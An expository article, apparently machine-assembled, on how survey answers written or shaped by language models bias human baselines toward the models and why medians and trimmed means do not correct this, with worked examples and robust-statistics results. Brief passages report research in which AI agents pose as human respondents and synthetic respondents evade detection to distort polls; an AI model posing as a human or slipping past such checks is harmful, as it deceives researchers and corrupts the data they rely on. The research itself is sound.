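# Survey answers that drift toward language models, and why medians and trimmed means do not correct them

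## How human answers from several panels are pooled and compared with a model's

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer most questions in opinion surveys, including questions about right and wrong. To find out how closely its answers match people's, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and measure the difference. Their estimate of what people answer is the *human baseline*. The people usually come from a *panel*, a pool that one provider recruits to take surveys. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared eleven models with people in the United States and Germany, used a panel of registered individuals who had agreed to take online surveys. About 500 of them answered each task, and each person rated eight short scenarios. The researchers matched the samples to the national population on attributes such as age and gender.

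Some respondents now use language models to write or shape their answers, so when human answers are compared with a model's, the human data may include answers that came partly or wholly from a model. Statisticians usually handle bad values with the median or the trimmed mean, but whether these help here depends on what kind of bad value a model-written answer is.

### What the baseline is for

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers, users and policymakers need human baselines to interpret AI evaluations, and that these baselines must become more rigorous and transparent. They are mainly concerned with tests of performance, where an answer can be right or wrong. Opinions and many moral judgements have no answer key, so a model's answers have to be compared with the human baseline instead.

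For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave them prompts for which the ideal response is a matter of judgement. Each person ranked four candidate responses to each of five to twenty prompts and explained the rankings. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used them to draft changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes. If the human rankings had drifted toward the model's, OpenAI would have found fewer disagreements and had less reason to revise the document.

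For questions with fixed answers, researchers can compare shares directly. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum, along with 51,776 verdicts by forum users, and asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given. Their measure for each dilemma is

agreement gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers saying "acceptable" |

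The gap is the difference between the share of people who call an action acceptable and the share of a model's answers that call it acceptable. It shows more than whether the model sides with the majority. A model that calls an action acceptable every time sides with the majority whether 51% or 99% of people agree, but the gap is 49 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Averaged over all the dilemmas, the gap was 25 points for the best GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a council that combined several models. Where people split about evenly, it widened to roughly 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models.

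Newer work with survey data shows gaps similar in size to those for forum users, who are not a survey sample. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4.1, answered eight questions as 640 fictional citizens. Their answers differed from those of the human population by an average of 23 to 31 points, depending on the model.

The later arithmetic uses made-up figures for an invented item, which describes an action and asks whether it is acceptable. Of people who answer without help, 40% say "acceptable", compared with 90% of the model's answers, so the true agreement gap is 50 points. This gap is wider than the averages above so that any change in it is easy to see.

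### Why researchers pool several panels

Researchers can't observe the 40% directly. They estimate it from a sample, and chance alone can make the sample's share differ noticeably from the true one. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. If 285 people answer a yes-or-no item, the 95% margin of error on the resulting share is about six points either way. Pooling seven samples of that size, about 2,000 people in total, reduces the margin to about two points.

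Panels also differ in whom they attract and how they screen participants. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that Amazon does little screening of workers on Mechanical Turk, the first platform that researchers used widely. The main filter is how often earlier clients rejected a worker's output. Academic researchers normally pay everyone who completes a study, so a bot or an inattentive participant can keep a good record.

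*Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Pew Research Center, 2016) measured how much the choice of survey provider matters. Pew, an American polling organisation, gave the same questionnaire to nine online samples from eight vendors and to its own panel, then compared some of the results with high-quality government statistics. Accuracy varied substantially between vendors, and only some biases were consistent across the online samples. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) reports a larger Pew study, which surveyed 29,937 adults through three panels that recruit by random sampling and three providers of opt-in samples, whose members volunteer.

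With results like these, a researcher who relies on one provider cannot tell whether a finding reflects people in general or only that panel. Using several panels gives some protection, but their answers then have to be combined. If the panels differed only through sampling error, an average that gave more weight to the more precise ones would be enough, as *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* explains for the parallel case of combining published studies. Panels usually also show *heterogeneity*, meaning differences beyond what sampling error explains, and the common choice is then a random-effects average. This assumes that each panel has its own true value and that these values are scattered around a common centre with variance τ². The purpose of the average, according to *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, is to estimate that centre. *Addressing the estimation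 of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* sets out the standard version, in which panel *i* gets a weight proportional to 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ² is the panel's sampling variance. Large panels therefore count for more, but less so as heterogeneity grows.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A random-effects average is still an average, and one bad panel can move it. Suppose seven panels report these percentages of "acceptable" answers to the invented item:

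38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 96

The last figure comes from a faulty file and should have been 40. The *mean* is the sum divided by the count, 336/7, or 48. The *median* is the middle value once the numbers stand in order, here the fourth, which is 40. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the lowest and of the highest values and averages the rest. With one value off each end, 38 and 96 go, and the remaining five average 40.4. The contrast grows if the fault is worse and the file reads 9,600:

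| Estimator | Result when the faulty value is 96 | Result when the faulty value is 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48 | about 1,406 |
| Median | 40 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 40.4 | 40.4 |

The ordinary mean and the median are both special cases of the trimmed mean. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) defines the trimmed mean as the average of the values that remain after dropping the *k* smallest and the *k* largest. It is the ordinary mean when *k* = 0 and the median when *k* is as large as possible.

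An estimator's *breakdown point* is the share of the data that can be bad before its value can be moved arbitrarily far. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* gives a breakdown point of zero for the mean, close to one half for the median in large samples, and about the share trimmed at each end for a trimmed mean. The mean's is zero because a single bad value can move it any distance. With seven numbers, the median can tolerate three extreme values, while the trimmed mean above can tolerate only one.

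This protection adds only about 6% to the mean's variance when 10% is trimmed from each end of clean, normally distributed data. Oliveira and colleagues trace the method to John Tukey, who proposed it in 1962 for data with outliers. They also cite Stigler's 1977 comparison on real data, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the very best estimators. A later reanalysis did not fully support Stigler's result, but it still found that the trimmed mean performed well.

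For a yes-or-no item, the median of individual answers shows only which side has the majority. If "acceptable" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the mean for the invented item is 0.40, the share of people who answered "acceptable", while the median is 0. The median is more useful for panel results, as in the list above, or for ratings on a scale. For instance, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from earlier studies in which people had rated options from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral).

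The choice of estimator affects the baseline enough that at least one reporting standard covers it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to say how they recruited the people in a human baseline. Developers must also briefly justify summarising the human results by anything other than the mean or the measure they report for the model.

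### The contamination model

An *assisted respondent*, a person who uses a language model to produce or shape some of their answers, may leave no visible trace, whereas a faulty file is easy to spot. Old data avoid this problem. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025), for example, compares frontier models with a nationally representative American sample whose answers to 116 moral vignettes date from 2015 or earlier, well before ChatGPT. Anyone who collects new answers has to allow for a mixture of assisted and unassisted ones.

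The usual way to describe one goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, and Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, call it the standard contamination model. In symbols,

P = (1 − ε)F + εG

F is the distribution of answers from unaided people, G is the distribution of answers from the contaminating source, and P is the distribution that the researcher observes. The *contamination rate* ε is the share of answers that come from G. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes a model for categorical data, such as survey answers, in which each answer comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from G with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, about one answer in ten comes from the contaminating source.

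In a survey, ε is the share of answers to a particular item that come from G, which may differ from the share of people who ever use a model. Someone may write a long moral justification with a chatbot and tick their age bracket without one, so ε can differ between items in the same questionnaire. Under F, 40% of answers to the invented item are "acceptable". G can be any distribution, such as the answers of people who click at random, of bots or of a language model. The researcher observes P but does not know ε or G.

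How much a robust estimator can do depends on what G looks like. The usual argument for the median and the trimmed mean assumes that the outliers have three features, which are easy to treat as one because scattered typing errors tend to have all three.

Such outliers are rare. *Robust estimators* introduces the mixture with a "small" ε, below one half. One branch of the theory lets ε shrink toward zero. Klooster and Nielsen observe that researchers commonly compute margins of error as though the data were clean, even when they are not. Rarity helps the median because a few extra values can move the middle of a sorted list by only a few places.

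The errors also fall on both sides of the true centre. Contamination is *symmetric* when its errors fall equally above and below the centre and so cancel. Klooster and Nielsen note that theory often requires this symmetry, and they show that the median can fail without it. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) goes further, stating that the contamination model makes sense for estimating the centre only if the contamination is symmetric. The textbook guarantee that a trimmed mean is unbiased likewise applies to symmetric distributions. For example, the one faulty value in the list of seven, 96, lay above the rest. Trimming removed a sound 38 to match it, so the result was 40.4 instead of 40.

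Common methods for handling outliers depend on how far the outliers lie from the rest of the data. *Robust estimators* describes outliers as observations that are very unlikely under the assumed distribution or remarkably different from the rest, and gives a common rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Trimming removes only the values at the ends. Under the Tukey estimator, a more elaborate method, values far enough from the centre have no influence. Klooster and Nielsen prove that this estimator recovers the true centre even when all the outliers lie on one side, but their proof assumes that the outliers move ever further from the centre as the sample grows.

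Bad survey answers can be rare, equally likely to be too high or too low, or far from what people say, and they can have any one of these features without the others. A provider's faulty software might affect one answer in a thousand and always push it upward. Careless respondents might supply a third of all ratings and scatter them evenly around the centre, well within the range of everyone else's. Do the answers that respondents get from a language model have all three features?

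## What it means for contamination to point toward the model

On a yes-or-no item, an answer taken from a language model cannot be an outlier, because the model's "acceptable" looks the same as a person's. Such answers may also be common. Their errors do not scatter evenly around the true value, since a model tends to give the same answer whoever asks the question. *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes the biases of language models as systematic and warns that people who answer surveys with AI tools can carry those biases into human data.

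Contamination is *directional* when it moves the result for each item toward the model's answer. For a single item, let *f* be the share of unaided people who answer "acceptable", *g* the share of the model's answers that are "acceptable", and *p* the share the researcher observes. The error in the human baseline is *p* − *f*, and the model's pull is *g* − *f*. Contamination is directional if the error and the pull have the same sign on every item where people and the model differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) defines the pull in the same way for forecasts, as the model's forecast on each question minus the forecast people had made before ChatGPT came out.

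The definition has to work item by item because models do not differ from people in one constant way. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews studies in which models come close to real public opinion on many items but lean toward socially desirable answers on sensitive ones. GPT-3.5 also exaggerated the hostility between partisan and racial groups about sevenfold when simulating survey respondents. A model's answers can therefore be higher than people's on one question and lower on another.

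The invented item from the previous section is item A. Item B is a second invented item, on which the model's answers are lower than people's instead of higher. If one answer in ten comes from the model, the results are as follows.

| Item | Unaided people | Model | Observed result | Error | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 45% | +5 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 65% | −5 | 50 | 45 |

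The errors average to zero across the items, yet both agreement gaps have shrunk. A researcher who compared these results with an older, clean survey and looked only at the average error would find nothing wrong. Medians and trimmed means do not correct the problem, because they rely on errors cancelling within each item. On item A, the model's answers push the result up and no other errors offset them.

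### How other bad answers move the results

Surveys contain other kinds of bad data, and any of them can look like contamination from a model on a single item. The next table adds item C, which 60% of people rate "acceptable", as does the model in 90% of its answers. It shows the agreement gap on each item when one answer in ten comes from the source listed in the left column.

| Source of one answer in ten | Gap on item A | Gap on item B | Gap on item C |
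|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| The model | 45 | 45 | 27 |
| Random clicking | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| Always answering "acceptable" | 44 | 53 | 26 |
| A campaign to lower the result on item A | 54 | 50 | 30 |

Only the model's answers narrow the gap on all three items. On item A alone, habitual yes-saying narrows it more than the model's answers do.

Random clicking pulls every yes-or-no item toward 50%. This narrows the gap between people and the model a little on items A and B, where they are on opposite sides of 50%, and widens it on item C. In *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, the survey firm SSRS describes "professional" respondents who answer at random to collect the payment as quickly as possible. Researchers can mistake these real people for bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association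 for Psychological Science, describes two researchers who took failed attention checks as a sign of bots, an assumption that a later paper criticised.

The wording of a question determines which way yes-saying biases the results. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Pew classed about 4% to 7% of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources as bogus and found that they tended to choose positive answers. Of the respondents who gave several answers unrelated to the question, 74% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but this group also gave unusually high support to the 2010 health care law, which Trump had tried to repeal. Reversing a question so that "yes" means the opposite would reverse the error from yes-saying, whereas a model that responds to the question's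 content should keep favouring the same side.

A sample of careful, unaided people can still give a wrong result if it contains too many members of one group. This shifts the result toward that group's views, and the researcher can often reduce the error by giving the group less weight. Weighting doesn't correct a model's answer submitted by a respondent of the right age and education. Unrepresentative sampling can also look like contamination that points toward the model. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, point out that the patterns models learn overrepresent the norms of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A panel with too many people from such backgrounds might therefore give answers close to the model's even if nobody used one.

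Rilla and colleagues cite 2025 work by Westwood, whose synthetic respondents could evade current detection methods and be used to distort the overall results deliberately. Someone who manipulates a poll this way has a language model write the answers, but chooses which question to target and which way the answers lean. The answers may well therefore move the result away from what the model would say if simply asked.

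### Three routes from the model into the data

Rilla and colleagues distinguish full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) uses the same three categories and also ranks research settings by risk. Tasks that require a lot of writing have the highest risk, and settings where researchers supervise participants or check their identity have lower risk. Browser-based cognitive tests are an emerging weak point.

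In full delegation, a respondent hands the whole study to an agent, a program that uses a language model to read the pages, click and type. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three of them ran on a local computer and cost only electricity to use. Delegated answers fit the contamination model directly, with the agents as the contaminating source.

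Partial mediation covers everything from help with translation to advice on what to answer. If the model only smooths the wording, the opinion is still the respondent's own. Lin's concern is with consultation that shapes how people arrive at a response. For ratings on a scale, one formula describes how far this goes:

Y = X + λ(M − X)

X is the rating the person would have given alone, M is the model's rating, and Y is the rating in the data. If λ is 0, the person ignores the model, and if λ is 1, the person copies it. Psychologists who study advice call λ the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice. If someone would have chosen 3 on a seven-point scale but chooses 4 after hearing the model's rating of 6, λ is one third.

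Suppose that 30% of respondents consult the model with this λ, and that unaided ratings average 3 both among them and among everyone else. The average in the data rises to 3.3, just as it would if 10% of respondents delegated completely. The shift in the average depends on the share of people who consult the model multiplied by λ, here 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. But complete delegation adds a cluster of 6s to the individual ratings, whereas partly shaped ratings stay close to what people would have chosen unaided.

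A yes-or-no answer cannot move part of the way toward the model's answer, so for such items λ can stand for the chance that a person who consults the model adopts its answer. The contamination rate is again the share of respondents who consult the model multiplied by λ.

People can like a model's advice and still not follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate to charity, some after talking it over with a language model or a human adviser. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The model itself gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but donations did not differ between people advised by the model, by a person or by no one, so λ was too small to detect on this decision.

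Spillover affects people who never open a chatbot during the survey. Rilla, Werner and colleagues describe three forms of it. Participants may expect language models to be present and adjust their behaviour, carry over habits from earlier conversations with a chatbot, or come to see using one in a study as normal. In the donation experiment, only 64% of the people whose adviser was human believed they had talked with a human, so many participants already suspect they are dealing with a model when they are not. This suspicion made little difference to donation decisions in that experiment, as the result was the same when the researchers kept only the pairs who believed they were talking with a person.

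Carry-over from earlier conversations may also fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested 200 American adults, some of whom reasoned about a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. All three chatbots shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, but the shift had faded by the next task. The study doesn't establish whether people moved toward the chatbots' answers. Spillover can also move people away from language models, since Rilla and colleagues expect some people to avoid phrases that sound like one.

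Spiro looked for a longer-lasting influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved toward the actual outcomes. Once Spiro controlled for the outcomes, the remaining movement toward the models was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It would be even harder to run on moral opinions, because they have no eventual outcome to control for.

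If spillover shifted everyone's views, the data would contain no outliers. For example, years of talking with chatbots could have raised the share of people who answer "acceptable" on item A from 40% to 45%. Each respondent answers alone and sincerely, so the contamination rate is zero, and a perfect robust estimator would return 45%. The researcher sees the same figure when one answer in ten comes from the model.

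Whether 45% is then an error depends on what the baseline is for. It is correct as an estimate of what people think now, but five points too high as an estimate of what they would think if language models did not exist, and only older data could reveal this. Rilla and colleagues ask when assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes part of the baseline. Lin asks the same question and concludes that researchers have to specify, for each study, whether they mean to measure the thinking of people alone or of people with their tools.

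### How much agreement the contamination adds

For delegated answers, the effect on agreement follows from the contamination model. Let G be the distribution of answers from the evaluated model, and suppose that assisted respondents submit answers from this same distribution. Subtracting G from both sides of P = (1 − ε)F + εG gives

P − G = (1 − ε)F − (1 − ε)G = (1 − ε)(F − G)

Contamination at rate ε multiplies every measured difference between people and the model by 1 − ε. At a rate of 10%, researchers measure 90% of the true gap, whether the model is above or below people. If every item has this rate, a gap of 50 points loses 5 and a gap of 10 loses 1, so the items stay in the same order and the pattern of disagreement looks normal.

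The same factor applies to averages on a rating scale and to the *total variation distance*, which compares two whole distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each answer option. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options and the model splits 10%, 20% and 70%, the distance is (40 + 10 + 50)/2, or 50 points. With 10% contamination, people appear to split 46%, 29% and 25%, and the distance falls to 45. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) instead used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare models with human experts on security surveys. Contamination reduces that measure to at most 1 − ε times its original value.

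Many researchers report a correlation across items instead of a gap. It shows whether the items that people rate highly are also those that the model rates highly. Let ρ be the true correlation, and assume that people's results and the model's results vary equally across items. The observed correlation is then

r = [(1 − ε)ρ + ε] / √[(1 − ε)² + ε² + 2ε(1 − ε)ρ]

The numerator contains an extra ε because part of the "human" result is the model's own result, which correlates perfectly with itself. The table uses a true correlation of 0.50.

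| Contamination rate | Observed gap on item A (true gap 50) | Observed correlation (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 35 | 0.73 |

A true correlation of 0.50 is a realistic starting point, since *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) reports average correlations between chatbots and people of 0.5 to 0.73, depending on the chatbot and the prompt. A contamination rate of 30% could therefore make a chatbot at the bottom of that range look like one at the top. The effect is larger if the model's results vary more from item to item than people's do. If the model's standard deviation is twice as large, 10% contamination raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.64 instead of 0.58.

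Random clicking pulls every item's result toward 50%, and yes-saying pulls it toward 100%. If either occurs at the same rate on every item, it shrinks the differences between items but leaves the results' correlation with the model's answers unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Answers from the model raise that correlation because they pull each item's result toward the model's own answer to that item.

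Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions can inflate its agreement with human labels. They asked crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York, with five people to each excerpt, and kept a label if at least three of the five chose it. They scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones with the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The three-out-of-five rule did not prevent the increase. Workers in the assisted condition all received suggestions for every excerpt, so respondents to an ordinary survey would be less exposed.

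Where people and the model already agree, contamination changes nothing, because if F equals G, then P equals both. One label in the New York data, "Discussion of post-pandemic future", comes close to this case. GPT-4 scored 0.81 on it against both the unaided and the assisted workers. For "Health Education & Support", where agreement had been poor, its score rose from 0.20 against the unaided workers to 0.76 against the assisted ones.

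The same can happen within a survey. The nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested wrote open-ended answers that differed widely from those of 3,242 people, but their ratings of matters such as trust in AI were not clearly separate from people's. Delegation would do little damage to the average of those ratings, but it could still hide differences between groups. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men choose an answer, and the model chooses it 40% of the time for both. With equal numbers of women and men, the total stays at 40% while the difference between them shrinks.

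### When respondents use a different model

A respondent may use one company's chatbot while the researcher evaluates another's. Let G be the answers from the respondents' model and G′ those from the evaluated model. The difference that the researcher measures is then

P − G′ = (1 − ε)(F − G′) + ε(G − G′)

The first term is the true difference, reduced as before. The second depends on how far apart the two models are, and it can increase or reduce the gap. On item A, the evaluated model's figure is 90% and people's is 40%. Suppose the respondents' model answers "acceptable" 70% of the time. With 10% contamination, the observed human result is 43%, and the gap falls from 50 points to 47. If the respondents' model instead answers "acceptable" 20% of the time, the observed human result is 38%, and the gap widens to 52 points.

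On a single item, contamination shrinks the gap between people and the evaluated model if it shifts the human result toward that model by less than twice the true gap. The shift is in that direction only if both models' figures are on the same side of people's figure. The respondents' model doesn't have to be close to the evaluated one, but when people and the evaluated model nearly agree, the shift can overshoot and widen the gap. If people's figure is 60%, the evaluated model's is 62% and the respondents' model's is 95%, a contamination rate of 20% raises the human result to 67%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 5.

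For whole distributions, the total variation distance shrinks if the two models are closer to each other than people are to the evaluated model. This simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. Across a questionnaire, some gaps may widen while the average gap narrows.

Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against those of unaided people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, but *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found little agreement between models on its security surveys.

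G and G′ can differ even when both come from the same model. Rilla and colleagues told each agent to present itself as human and gave it an age and a gender. A researcher who evaluates the underlying model without those instructions may get different answers.

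## Why the median and the trimmed mean stay biased within one panel

Contamination at rate ε moves a panel's mean or share the fraction ε of the way toward the model's answer. Robust statistics, which studies estimators such as the median and the trimmed mean, has dealt with one-sided contamination since the 1960s. Its main result favours the median and shows a limit on how far contamination can move it, but doesn't correct the shift that remains.

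### Huber's two problems

*Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) describes two problems that Huber posed in 1964 about the contamination model. One was to find the estimator with the lowest large-sample variance under the worst symmetric contamination. Huber's solution, now known as the Huber estimator, treats values near the centre as the mean does and limits the effect of values further out.

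The other problem was to find the estimator with the smallest worst-case bias when the contamination can have any shape, including lying entirely on one side. The solution is the median, because no other *translation-equivariant* estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. An estimator is translation-equivariant if it rises by one point whenever all the answers rise by one point.

The variance problem rules out bias by assuming that contamination is symmetric. The estimators in question then converge on the true centre as the data accumulate, and only their variance remains to be minimised. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, a set of course notes, describes this as a technical advantage with serious practical limitations. Answers from a language model violate the symmetry assumption wherever they differ from people's answers.

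Martin and Zamar (1986), in *Min-max Bias Robust M-estimates of Scale*, wrote that the bias result stood in a "somewhat neglected section" of Huber's paper and that Huber had played it down in favour of the theory of variance.

Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, allowed asymmetric contamination but assumed that the asymmetry tends to zero as the sample grows. The bias then tends to zero too, and Jaeckel could compare estimators by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. That assumption doesn't fit a survey panel, because a researcher who recruits 2,000 people instead of 500 should expect about the same share of assisted respondents.

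Robust statistics has studied asymmetric contamination. Fraiman and colleagues looked for estimators that control bias and variance together under contamination of any shape. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) lists further work on worst-case bias, including results for measures of spread and for regression. It still credits the 1964 paper with showing that the median is optimal for worst-case bias.

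### The median's worst-case bias

Suppose a panel returns 1,000 ratings of an item, and 100 of them come from a model, all above the median. The 500 ratings below the median then all come from the 900 unaided respondents. The observed median is therefore higher than 55.6% of the unaided ratings (500/900) instead of 50%.

For any contamination rate ε, the observed median *b* satisfies (1 − ε)F(*b*) = 1/2, where F(*b*) is the share of unaided ratings at or below *b*. If unaided ratings follow a normal distribution with a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the solution is

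b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the value below which that share of the normal distribution lies. Loh (2023) derives this formula in the lecture slides *Robust statistics* and notes that in the worst case all the contamination is on one side. The result does not depend on how far above the middle the contaminating ratings lie.

| Contamination rate | Position of the observed median among unaided ratings | Bias in standard deviations |
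|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | 55.6% | 0.140 |
| 0.20 | 62.5% | 0.319 |
| 0.40 | 83.3% | 0.967 |

The bias is small at low contamination rates, but it grows faster than the contamination rate, more than doubling between 10% and 20%. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a bias of 0.14 standard deviations is about a fifth of a point.

Larger samples do not reduce this bias. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error under contamination is of the order of σ²(1/n + ε²), where σ is the standard deviation, n the sample size, and ε the contamination rate. No estimator can achieve a better order of error when ε is below one fifth. With 2,000 respondents and 10% contamination, 1/n is 0.0005 and ε² is 0.01, twenty times as large. Recruiting 8,000 respondents instead would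 cut 1/n to a quarter of its value but would not change ε².

A larger sample can make conclusions worse, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong value. Fraiman and colleagues simulated 10,000 normal samples at each of several sizes, put the contaminating values 4 standard deviations above the centre, and computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the Huber estimator. At 10% contamination, 91% of the intervals contained the true centre for samples of 20 values, but only 39% did for samples of 200. At 20% contamination, almost none did for samples of 200.

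Fraiman and colleagues then derived intervals that allow for the worst-case bias. For 500 values and 10% contamination, the interval extends about 0.24 standard deviations either way, compared with about 0.09 for the usual interval around the mean of clean data. The best estimator for these intervals comes closer to the median as the sample or the contamination rate grows. That supports using the median in large contaminated samples, but only with a much wider margin of error than researchers normally report.

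The trimmed mean has the same limitation. Oliveira and colleagues bound its error by the sum of two terms. One reflects random fluctuation and shrinks as the sample grows, while the other depends on the contamination rate, and a larger sample does not reduce it. No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor. Their result also requires the researcher to choose how much to trim based on the contamination rate, which nobody running a survey knows.

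Loh outlines a proof that no translation-equivariant estimator can have a smaller worst-case bias than the median. The proof relies on two different populations being able to produce the same data. Suppose the observed ratings form a symmetric hump centred at 0.14, and the contamination rate is 10%. The same hump could come from unaided ratings centred at 0 with the contamination above them, or from unaided ratings centred at 0.28 with the contamination below them. An estimator returns the same number in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them.

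Nothing in the shape of this hump reveals the contamination. If unaided ratings are centred at 0, the contaminating ratings that make up the rest of the hump average about 1.4 standard deviations above that centre, and fewer than 2% of them lie beyond 3. The mean and the median of the observed ratings are both 0.14, so comparing them would not alert a researcher to the problem. A researcher could tell the two cases apart only with outside information, such as the direction in which the model's answers lie.

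### What the breakdown point leaves out

The median's breakdown point of one half is consistent with this bias, because it means only that the error stays finite when less than half the data is contaminated. Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. The median can be 0.97 standard deviations too high at 40% contamination and about 2.06 too high at 49%, and it has not broken down in either case.

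The breakdown point is even less informative for ratings, because a rating scale has fixed ends. A respondent who copies a chatbot's rating cannot enter a value like the 9,600 in the faulty file. On a scale from 1 to 7, answers can differ by at most six points, so 10% contamination cannot move even the mean by more than 0.6 points.

### When the mean is less biased than the median

The median's worst-case bias is the smallest available, but in some cases the median can be more biased than the mean. The next table gives each estimator's bias at a contamination rate of 10%, in standard deviations of the unaided ratings. It assumes a very large sample, normally distributed unaided ratings and a model that always gives the same rating. The trimmed mean drops 10% of the ratings from each end.

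| Distance of the model's rating from people's centre | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

If the model's rating lies 3 standard deviations from people's centre, the median has less than half the bias of the mean, and the trimmed mean falls in between. At a distance of 1 standard deviation, the order reverses. The true agreement gap is then 1 standard deviation, but the researcher would measure 0.90 with the mean, 0.875 with the trimmed mean and 0.86 with the median. Under these assumptions, the median is less biased than the mean only at distances above about 1.4 standard deviations, and the trimmed mean is less biased than the mean only above about 2.

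If 100 of 1,000 ratings come from the model, a trimmed mean that drops the 100 lowest and the 100 highest can still keep all of the model's ratings. When the model's rating is 1 standard deviation above the centre, more than 100 people who answered without help gave higher ratings, so the 100 highest ratings all come from them. Trimming therefore raises the model's share from 10% to 12.5%, or 100 of the remaining 800 ratings.

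If the model's rating is 3 standard deviations above the centre, about 99 of the 100 highest ratings come from the model. Trimming removes those 100 ratings, but it also removes the 100 lowest, which all come from unaided people. Nearly all the high ratings from unaided people remain, without the low ratings that would balance them, and this raises the average by 0.21.

Heavier trimming doesn't solve the problem. With 20% removed from each end, the bias from a distant model rating falls from 0.21 to 0.16, but the bias from a rating 1 standard deviation away rises from 0.125 to about 0.155. At that distance, the trimmed mean is more biased than the median and about 1.5 times as biased as the mean.

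An *influence function* describes this trade-off in general. It is the change in an estimate when a tiny share of the data moves to one value, divided by that share. For a small contamination rate ε, the bias is roughly ε times the influence of the contaminating value. For normal data with a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the influence of a value *x* above the centre is as follows.

| Estimator | Influence of a value *x* | At *x* = 1 | At *x* = 3 |
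|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | *x* | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% trimmed mean | *x*/0.8, up to a limit of 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Median | 1.25 everywhere | 1.25 | 1.25 |

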